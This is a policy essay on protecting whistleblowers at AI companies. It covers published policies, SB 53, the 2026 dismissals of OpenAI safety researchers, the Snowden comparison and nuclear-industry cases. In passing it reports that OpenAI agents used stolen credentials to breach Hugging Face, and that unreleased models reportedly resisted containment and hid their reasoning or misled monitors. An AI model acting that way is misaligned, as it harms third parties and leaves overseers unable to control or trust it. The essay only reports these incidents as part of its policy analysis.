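In October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found the policy general, with few specific protections. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee later sued. Most staff work at will, so OpenAI can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal.

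In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches anonymously to the official in charge of the policy. Complaints about that official could go to the board. This channel covered only breaches of that policy. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy too. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs.

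AIWI has campaigned since mid-2025 for every developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. When the campaign began, only one of its six target companies had done so. The campaign asks for two levels of openness. The first is to publish the policy itself, so that employees know where to go and can compare employers before accepting a job. The second is to also publish how many reports the company received and what came of them. OpenAI had not committed to the second level when Transformer wrote about it. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

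Some insiders told AIWI that they did not understand their company's channel and felt uncomfortable asking about it. One expected that using it would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Publishing a policy takes little effort and might help staff understand the channel. Publishing statistics on reports would reveal more, but they would be harder to interpret. If a company with 3,000 employees received two reports in a year, it might be very well run, or its staff might be afraid. The share of people who gave their names when reporting and the number who later complained of retaliation would help to show which.

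California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports about catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

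This last duty means a manager can't keep an unwelcome report from the board. But SB 53 only requires companies to open the process to the employees it protects, who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so a company could legally turn away the product engineer who discovers the missing test. The law also doesn't require companies to publish any figures. Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small team. If only four people knew that the test was missing, the manager who skipped it could probably guess who reported it.

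The European Union's whistleblowing directive covers far more people. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally set up an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. According to Transformer, the EU also launched a secure tool for reports about AI in late 2025, so employees who distrust their company's channel can report there instead.

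### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had used stolen credentials to get in. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate, and also gave access to Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

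On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later cited a pattern of misconduct without disclosing specific violations. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

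Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood.

The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they posted online. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a news site. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see.

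Each gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said he was told verbally, never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

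Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), adds that by Wang's account she opened the email accidentally and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had acted after "a thorough investigation", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

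| Disputed point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | All three broke clear policies on handling it | They never shared it with anyone outside the company |
| Contact with evaluators | The violations went beyond this | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave their outside contacts as the reason |
| Safety concerns | These played no part | The stated reasons were pretexts |

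Only a few facts are undisputed. OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped to investigate its most embarrassing incident, and it has published no evidence of wrongdoing by them. The Signal chats are weak evidence either way. Disappearing messages give an employer reason for suspicion because it cannot check what its staff sent, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The researchers can't use the messages to clear themselves either, because they have been deleted.

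Wang may also have attracted attention for her views on the pace of AI development. The researchers' letter credits her with coining "pacing", a term for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. NPR reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for this in July, so her view was not unusual and does not by itself explain why she lost her job.

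OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, since they could reveal the information it wants to protect. But the three people it dismissed already know what they worked on, so OpenAI could give them a written explanation. It could also let an independent lawyer, bound to secrecy, read the file and announce whether the evidence supported the dismissals.

OpenAI's silence weakens the argument that confidentiality makes people more candid. Employees who don't know which conversations led to three colleagues losing their jobs are likely to avoid all such conversations, including permitted ones. The researchers, who are not neutral, wrote that current staff were already "afraid to speak". OpenAI could have reduced that fear by explaining which rule the researchers had broken.

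After the first reports of the dismissals, Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent the company 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

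Such a letter does not oblige a company to answer, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power. The week the dismissals became public, he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. His office is also one of the authorities that safety staff can report to under SB 53.

### Telling an outside evaluator

Soon after the news broke, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside the company, but not those who disclose to private third parties or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that covered disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that the lack of legal protection did not make the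 dismissals right, and said he had no firm opinion on them because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom.

Section 1102.5 would therefore protect an engineer who wrote to the attorney general about the missing test, but probably not one who sent the same message to a friend at METR.

There are sensible reasons to protect reports to officials but not to private groups. Officials work under laws on confidential information and can demand documents to check a report. A private group has no such powers, and anyone can found one and call it a safety organisation. If the law protected disclosures to all of these groups, a company could not legally fire an employee who gave its most sensitive research to a group with poor security or one funded by a competitor.

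Outside evaluators now do some of the work that a regulator would do in other industries. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI in August about its cybersecurity incidents, the company referred him partly to assessments by METR and Redwood, according to Representative Casar's office (2026). Casar called the response insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) also relied on warnings about technical changes in GPT-6 Astra from outside researchers, some of whom had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. Congress was learning about a serious incident largely from organisations that had no legal right to investigate it.

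The White House has since given evaluators a larger role. In late September several AI companies signed its accord on superintelligence, and one of the four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days later, which Koch and his co-authors see as evidence that companies will share only what suits them. Their conclusion depends partly on the researchers' account, since OpenAI denies that it dismissed them over contact with METR.

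Even if OpenAI's account were entirely true, the commitment would have a weakness. Nolan reports that METR and Redwood had only six days at the company, and an evaluator with so little time depends on employees to tell it where to look. Suppose METR asks the engineer whether a developer ran all its promised tests. The engineer could be fired for answering truthfully, but a vague answer could lead METR to miss the problem. The company could then cite METR's report as evidence that it was safe.

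Bullock's objection applies to a general right to share information with private groups, but Congress could pass a narrower rule protecting employees who give truthful information to an evaluator their company has engaged. The rule could require that the information fall within the evaluation and that the evaluator keep it confidential. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a partial precedent from finance, since it forbids officers and directors of listed companies to mislead or coerce their auditors. A company that has already agreed to an evaluation would have little reason to object.

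This rule would help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR during the investigation. It probably would not protect private chats with a Redwood researcher about other matters, or Balesni's work with other companies. It would not help Wang if OpenAI's only reason was the executive's email. Gitau and colleagues' proposal to protect evaluators from retaliation would complement the rule, because an evaluator who fears losing access may not want to hear the truth.

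### Proving why someone lost a job

Even with better rules about who may receive a report, it can be hard to establish why a company dismissed an employee. The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. She had also been accused of discrimination, which she denies. Both could have contributed to her dismissal if managers who disliked her objections were quicker to act on the accusation.

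She might have no whistleblower claim in any case. Erotica does not fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, and section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law. A company can dismiss an at-will employee over a disagreement about a product. Without a protected report, the contributing-factor test could not help her. For the same reason, the three researchers may be unable to challenge OpenAI's motives in court unless they had also raised concerns with managers or officials.

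An earlier dispute at OpenAI began when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom the company dismissed in 2024, wrote a memo criticising its cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. By his account, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, searched for a reason to dismiss him, and settled on a leak of information that was not secret. He said the company told him explicitly that he would have kept his job without the memo. This is only his side, and thezvi treats it with caution, noting that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

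Few employees get such a direct statement of motive, so most have to rely on timing to show retaliation. Timing is weak evidence when an employee's job is to raise concerns. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, 160 of whom have raised a concern in the past three months, and it dismisses five of the 200 for genuine misconduct. Even if it ignores who complained, on average four of those five will have raised a recent concern. A dismissal soon after a complaint would be much more suspicious for a product engineer who had complained once in three years.

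A comparison with other employees would be more informative. OpenAI's treatment of Wang would look like a pretext if it had let other staff off with a warning for opening an email by mistake, but her case would be much weaker if it had dismissed everyone who did the same. Only the company has those records, and an employee usually has to sue to see them. An answer to Casar's question about other dismissals would provide part of the comparison, but he asked only about people who had raised concerns or talked to outside groups. An investigator would also need to know how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules and had never complained.

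Before dismissing anyone who works on safety, a company that wanted staff to trust its channel could write down the reason, have someone outside the legal team and the employee's chain of command check how it had treated similar breaches, and let the employee appeal to independent directors. In an urgent case, such as a suspected theft of model weights, it could suspend the person's access at once and review the case afterwards. These steps would delay some justified dismissals by a few weeks. They would also give the company a record to show a court, which would help if it had acted honestly.

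## The Snowden comparison: when people go public because they distrust official channels

People who trust neither their employer nor the authorities sometimes go to the press. Edward Snowden is the best-known example, and writers on AI have compared future AI whistleblowers with him since 2013. The comparison fits an engineer at a private AI company rather badly, but would fit well if the government classified the engineer's work or ran the project.

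### What Snowden did

Snowden worked in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. He copied a huge number of classified documents, flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave many of them to journalists. The first story, on 5 June, revealed a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Later stories described how the NSA obtained data from internet companies such as Google and Facebook.

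Snowden could have complained through official channels, such as an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within a government agency. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also allowed intelligence staff, including contractors, to take urgent concerns to the intelligence committees of Congress through an inspector general. However, the act did not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive forbade it in 2012 but did not clearly cover contractors. A few months later, Congress passed a law to protect employees of federal contractors, but exempted the intelligence agencies.

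Even if Snowden had been better protected, an inspector general might have told him that the phone programme was legal, because a secret court had repeatedly approved it and the intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on one of those committees and opposed the programme, could only hint at it in public because it was classified.

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials and that none of them had acted. The NSA said it could find only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers how executive orders rank against statutes and did not report any wrongdoing. In 2016 the House intelligence committee rejected his account, finding no evidence that he had taken his concerns to any oversight official, and said he was not a whistleblower. It also noted that he began copying documents in bulk eight months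 before what he called his breaking point, a March 2013 hearing at which the director of national intelligence denied that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans.

The committee is probably right that Snowden never made a formal complaint, because one would normally have left a record. His account of conversations with colleagues and supervisors is hard to check, since these would not normally be recorded. The committee was also judging a man who had exposed programmes it was supposed to oversee.

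### What the leaks changed and what they cost

In June 2013 prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. He has lived in Russia ever since.

Two years later a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the law the government relied on did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026) cites the case to support the claim that a court found NSA programmes unconstitutional, but the judges did not decide the constitutional question. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records and the agency needed a court's approval to search them.

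The security expert Bruce Schneier, who studied some of the documents for the Guardian, thinks little changed overall. He writes in *Snowden Ten Years Later* (2023) that the NSA cancelled a few programmes but is no less aggressive about surveillance, and that nobody has restricted its legal powers. He overlooks the 2015 law in that last claim, but it dealt mainly with Americans' phone records, and Congress has since renewed the law behind the internet programme more than once.

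People disagree even more about the damage. The House committee said Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with privacy, and had done tremendous harm to national security. Most of the evidence for that harm is classified, so outsiders can't assess it. Schneier wrote in 2013 that the journalists published only what a story needed, redacted it carefully, and did not intend to release the many documents that could hurt the United States.

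Schneier's account also shows that leaked secrets can be exposed even when journalists are careful about what they publish. He printed top-secret documents in a hotel lobby, and once took the wrong thumb drive to dinner, leaving an unencrypted one full of secrets in his room. He was sure that several major governments had copies of everything held by Glenn Greenwald, the journalist he was helping. If he was right, those governments could also read the documents that newspapers withheld.

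### A pledge to leak

Joshua Fox's *Snowdenizing UFAI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2013, the year of Snowden's leaks, applied the case to AI. UFAI means "unfriendly AI", or AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Fox thought American defence and intelligence agencies might secretly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, much as the government had built the atomic bomb. He expected such a project to ignore warnings from its own staff, so he suggested that AI researchers sign a pledge to fight unsafe AGI development through internal channels, with outside allies, "or even by revealing the risks to the public".

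Fox was more interested in the fear of leaks than in leaks themselves. If managers knew that many good researchers had signed, they would vet applicants more strictly and restrict access to files, which would slow the project. He noted that after Snowden, the NSA began requiring two people to be present when anyone opened a sensitive file.

Several commenters predicted that the pledge would backfire because a secret project would avoid hiring anyone who had signed it. If 30 out of 100 qualified researchers worry about safety and half of those 30 sign, a project that hires only from the other 85 would see the share of its recruits who worry about safety fall from 30% to about 18%. Fox hoped that the pledge would become so common that every project would need to hire people who had signed it, but the commenter who raised the problem saw no way to achieve that.

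Another commenter doubted that managers had much to fear. About five million Americans held high security clearances, and perhaps 10 or 20 people had leaked secrets for ethical reasons in two decades. Even 20 leaks would be one for every five million years of work by people with clearances. At that rate, a secret AI project with 5,000 staff would have about a 0.5% chance of such a leak in five years. If AI researchers were ten times as likely to leak, the chance would still be about 5%. Fox replied that bureaucracies overreact to small risks, and the NSA's new rules support that claim.

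A leak might also backfire. One commenter argued that the government would speed the project up and hide it better, since rivals would now know about it. Another pointed out that leaks hurt careful projects too. Fox replied that an ethical researcher would expose only the unsafe projects. But researchers often disagree about which projects are unsafe.

The objection about hiring seems the most serious, though the plan would also hamper safety work if managers responded by showing test results to fewer people. A more promising idea came from a commenter who suggested that people outside the field pledge money to anyone who suffered a great loss by exposing the risks of AGI. AIWI's defence grants now do something similar for people who report lawfully.

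A few people still want to encourage leaks of secret material. Samuel Shadrach asked for money on the funding site Manifund in 2025 to support people who leak classified information about AI, with Snowden as the model. Shadrach argues that one insider with clear evidence might convince more people than hundreds of speculative arguments, and hopes that the public alarm would lead to a worldwide ban on AI research. The first claim is plausible, but it assumes that a conclusive document exists. Even if one does, a worldwide ban would go far beyond the effect of Snowden's leaks, which changed one American law.

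### Where the comparison fits

The table compares Snowden with two people who might go to the press about a dangerous AI model.

| | Snowden | Employee on ordinary work at a private AI company | Worker on a classified AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Contractor to a spy agency | Private company | The government or a contractor |
| Main legal risk of going to the press | Prison | Dismissal and a lawsuit | Prison |
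| What the evidence can show | A programme already in operation | A present fact, or a judgement about future risk | A present fact, or a judgement about future risk |
| The government's role | Ran the programme | Can receive the report and act on it | Runs or pays for the project, and receives the report |

An employee of a private company faces very different legal risks from Snowden's, but could still commit a federal crime by stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit. That would be difficult if an engineer had only told a journalist that the company skipped a test for bioweapon risks. Someone who took the model itself, or gave a foreign government its technical details, would face far greater legal risk.

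AI whistleblowers may also lack evidence as clear as Snowden's. The Verizon order was a short document that any reader could understand, and it proved what the government was doing at the time. Test records that lack an expected bioweapon test are similar evidence. But a leaked memo in which a researcher warns that the next model may escape human control proves only that someone at the company believed it. The memo can still matter if executives were telling the public the opposite.

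The most important difference may be that every official Snowden could lawfully report to worked for the government that ran the programme. The engineer at a private company can write to California's attorney general, who had no part in building the model and can demand the missing records. This argument is weaker if the authority's government depends on the company's models or wants the company to beat a foreign rival.

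The comparison is closer for reporting inside the company. Like Snowden, the engineer knows something that outsiders cannot discover and may have to report it to the people who approved it. At OpenAI, executives reportedly overruled the two employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. An employee with that experience might distrust a company hotline as much as Snowden distrusted the NSA.

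AI secrets may also be harder for journalists to handle. Greenwald needed Schneier to explain the more technical NSA documents. A reporter with the results of a bioweapon test would need a biologist to say which passages could help a terrorist, and each extra reader might lose a copy. By 2023 Schneier considered everything in Snowden's files out of date, but instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for much longer.

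### What an official channel can prevent

A government-endorsed channel is meant to make this kind of leak unnecessary. An official with clearance can read the whole test report, including the parts that should not be published, and can order the company to hand over more information. Even the Right to Warn signatories wanted people to try such a channel before going public.

Snowden's case shows that a reporting channel needs more than a legal basis. He could have used an official channel in 2013, but it offered contractors little protection and would have sent his report to people who already knew about the programme. An AI authority would be more credible if its investigators had played no part in approving the project they were investigating and if they told the whistleblower what they found.

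Even a trustworthy channel has little to offer someone who objects to an official policy, because investigators deal with broken rules and hidden dangers. Snowden thought the public should decide whether the government could collect everyone's phone records, and an inspector general could not have arranged that without revealing the programme. An AI researcher who thinks companies should stop building more powerful models has a similar problem, since there may be no violation to report and the researcher mainly wants to change public opinion. But a researcher at a private company can usually make that argument openly without revealing secrets.

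### If the government ran the project

The comparison with Snowden would become almost exact if the United States government took over the most advanced AI work. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Even without such a project, an engineer at a private company who tests a model under a classified contract would already be in much the same position as Snowden.

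Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for technical staff, open to contractors as well as government employees. Many agencies have channels that only make leaders aware of a disagreement. This one would have to resolve it:

1. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous submits the concern. A representative can present it so that the researcher stays anonymous.
2. A small panel reviews it. The members should understand the technical question and work outside the researcher's chain of command.
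3. If the researcher thinks the panel has not dealt with the concern, the researcher can appeal.

The project would also let any member of the technical staff briefly pause a training run, but extending the pause would require senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. The project would model its urgent warnings on CRITIC, a government system that sends the president and other leaders intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

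This would give a worried researcher much better options than Snowden had. But everyone in the process would still work for the project or the government, and the panel might come from the project's own audit team. If the president wanted to beat China to AGI, they would all be under pressure to let the work continue. The proposal includes a civilian-led board of technical experts to limit this pressure, and Congress would give the board the power to block important decisions.

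It is unclear whether the law would protect people who used the channel. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, has called protection for existing dissent channels "untested". The 2013 law for federal contractors uses the "substantial and specific danger" test, which may be hard to meet for AI risks. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard is much broader and would cover almost any sincere warning about AGI. It is easier to justify inside a secret project, where the warning goes only to people with clearance, than as a rule for the whole industry.

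The 2013 law also still exempts the intelligence agencies. Congress gave their contractors some protection in 2018, but left enforcement to inspectors general and the president, so a worker can't take a retaliation case to court as other contractors' employees can. If the NSA ran the AGI project, its contractors would have only this weaker protection.

### The 2026 bill on contractors

A bill now before Congress could remove the exemption for intelligence agencies. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, on 21 May 2026 without debate. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) deletes the exemption and names intelligence agencies among the bodies the law covers. The bill would also protect workers who refuse an order to break a law connected with a government contract. Officials would have no authority to ask a contractor to retaliate, so an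 agency could not lawfully tell an AI company to get rid of an engineer who had complained.

The House version, H.R. 5578 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026), contains most of the same improvements but leaves the exemption in place. It reached the Senate's calendar on 21 July, according to the U.S. Congress.

On 30 November the House took up the Senate's bill "as amended", under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, as Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) explains. Supporters won a voice vote. Glenn Grothman, the Republican managing the bill, then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the final vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Members routinely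 make this objection to get a recorded vote. The amendment's wording matters more, because if it follows the House's July text, NSA contractors will gain little from the bill.

The bill could also matter to AI staff who never touch classified work. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger and, much like the existing law, does not say that the danger must come from the government contract. An engineer whose company sells a model to a federal agency could argue that the protection also covers dangers from the company's other models. A court might reject this argument, but it would be worth making for someone SB 53 does not cover.

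Government employees on such a project could face new restrictions, because in September 2026 the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding the use of non-disclosure agreements at federal agencies. Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that Democrats from Virginia responded with a bill to let whistleblowers sue if an agency punished them for breaking such an agreement.

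### Should leakers have a public-interest defence?

None of these protections would help a worker who took classified information to a newspaper. Thoelecke explains that the defendant's motive is irrelevant under the Espionage Act. An engineer who revealed that a secret project had skipped a bioweapon test could not argue at trial that the public needed to know. Snowden has said he would return to the United States for trial only if he could make that argument.

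The Espionage Act Reform Act, a 2022 bill that did not pass, would have required prosecutors to show that the defendant meant to harm national security or help a foreign government. Its sponsors included Democrats and a Republican. But the requirement would not have applied to people who held security clearances and had signed non-disclosure agreements, so the bill would not have helped Snowden or the engineer.

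The legal scholar Yochai Benkler has proposed a broader defence, which Thoelecke largely supports. The leaker would have to show that the conduct they exposed reasonably seemed illegal or revealed systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. They would also have to show that they took reasonable steps to limit the harm and used a channel suited to informing the public. The government could still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the leak threatened specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed the expected benefits.

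The engineer might meet Benkler's conditions. Skipping a required safety test could count as systemic incompetence, and the engineer could describe the gap without revealing how the test worked. The government would then have to show why the public could not safely know about it. But courts would presume a disclosure was reasonable only if it concerned certain subjects, such as human rights violations and surveillance abuses. Dangerous AI is not one of them, so a judge would have to decide whether the engineer's disclosure was reasonable.

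Judges could also consider what happened after the leak, including court rulings, government reforms and changes in public opinion. That would help Snowden, given the court decision and the law of 2015. It is less useful to someone still deciding whether to leak, because they can't know how courts and voters will react.

Thoelecke would also require leakers to try the official channels first or show that trying would have been futile. If the House committee is right, Snowden did not try them, so his defence would depend on showing futility. He could point out that the people who received complaints already knew about the phone programme. An engineer who skipped a working dissent channel on a government AGI project would find it much harder to claim futility.

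The main argument against any such defence is that a trial comes too late to undo a leak that helped an enemy copy a model. The defence might also encourage leaks by people who wrongly expect a jury to agree with them. A more cautious option is to leave the offence unchanged but let judges reduce the sentence. Thoelecke describes a proposal under which judges would consider how the leaker disclosed the information, what alternatives were available and whether reforms followed. That would be fairer to people like Snowden, but the chance of a shorter prison sentence is unlikely to persuade many people to speak.

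### Going public without secrets

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a public post. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He said their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not claim it was fake. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in public.

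Coxon gave up a lot of money by quitting two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though it does not make his forecast more accurate.

Some colleagues still at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter signed anonymously. The companies are different, but the two cases suggest that staff can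 now discuss the general danger more openly, at least at Anthropic.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. This is a reasonable criticism of the post as a political argument, but a warning can be useful without a solution. A bigger weakness is that the post gave a regulator little to investigate, because Coxon expressed a judgement about the whole industry and the most checkable part, what executives said in private, depended on his word.

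In November, other insiders made more specific claims, but anonymously. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. They also said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

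OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed early training of one recent model to improve security.

The number of sources makes the story more credible than a single anonymous complaint. But some of them worked outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many had seen the tests themselves rather than heard about them from colleagues. The employees also took a risk, because a company that identified them could probably fire them for revealing confidential information.

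| | Gave their name? | Gave the press documents? | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Yes | Yes | The government was collecting phone records in bulk |
| Coxon | Yes | No | AI companies are taking unacceptable risks |
| Axios' sources | No | None that Axios mentions | Unreleased models are very hard to control |

An anonymous source could make such a claim more convincing by handing over test results, but the results might help the company identify the source. Snowden avoided this problem by revealing his name, but he could then never safely go home. An authority could check the same claim against the company's complete records, so its findings would not have to depend on the document that might identify the source.

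## How nuclear power, aviation and car safety treat whistleblowers

Since 1978, Congress has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems, and it extended that protection to airline workers in 2000 and car industry workers in 2012. In all three industries, insiders have exposed hazards that regulators had missed or tolerated. These insiders have often fared badly, and the Labor Department upholds only about 1% of the retaliation complaints it decides.

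### Galatis and the Millstone fuel pool

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars nuclear employers from punishing workers who report safety violations or refuse to take part in them. Like S. 1792, it uses the contributing-factor test. Workers report dangers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and stations inspectors at them. They take retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate them. The NRC can also penalise a company for retaliating.

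In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities in Connecticut, was ordering a part for the system that cooled used fuel at the Millstone 1 reactor. Used fuel stays hot for years, so plants keep it in a pool of water. Galatis looked up how much heat the pool could safely take. Time's *Nuclear Warriors* reports that the safety analysis covered 8 million BTUs of heat, while the company was putting in 23 million. He later stated in a petition, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*, that during refuelling Northeast moved all 580 fuel assemblies into a pool authorised to hold a third of that number. The plant's logs showed that the company had sometimes started moving fuel 65 hours after shutdown, a quarter of the required wait.

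Galatis described the problem in a memo in June 1992. The company did nothing for three months, until he filed a formal notice of violation and an experienced colleague, Betancourt, backed him. When Galatis threatened to go to the NRC in 1993, a vice president, Eric DeBarba, set up a task force. DeBarba told Time that the pool had never boiled and that there would be plenty of time to fix any problem. He called the dispute "legitimate professional differences of opinion".

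The NRC did little better at first. Time reports that Galatis waited four months to hear from an NRC investigator, who then discussed his allegations with the company. The NRC called this breach of confidentiality "inadvertent". Betancourt gave evidence to an NRC inspector in July 1995, and within a week a personnel officer went through the company's termination policies with him. In August, Galatis petitioned the NRC to act against the plant. The NRC rejected the petition as outside the scope of the relevant rules, and two weeks later it changed the licence to let the company move the fuel.

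The NRC's inspector general then found that Northeast had been moving fuel improperly for 20 years. NRC staff had known about the practice without realising that it broke the rules. In December 1995 the NRC demanded a review of every system at Millstone 1, with results given under oath, to decide whether the plant should keep its licence. By early 1996 Northeast had shut all three reactors at the site. The NRC (1996) blamed the company's management and the work environment for continuing problems in handling employees' concerns. Before any reactor could restart, the company had to write a plan for dealing with those concerns and hire an independent organisation to oversee it.

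The NRC proposed fining Northeast Utilities $2.1 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. According to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*, repairs cost at least $1 billion and Millstone 1 never reopened. Losing permission to operate was therefore a far greater threat to the company than the fine.

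Galatis left in 1996 with a severance agreement, after four years of pressure. Another Connecticut nuclear whistleblower, Del Core, applied for more than 250 jobs and never worked in the industry again. In 1999 the NRC found that Northeast had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995 for raising safety concerns. It had more difficulty judging some 1996 dismissals. NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) recounts that the agency's staff first decided that discrimination had probably occurred and then reversed themselves. A review team later found too little evidence of discrimination. Even a regulator with investigators and legal powers may be unable to establish why a company dismissed someone.

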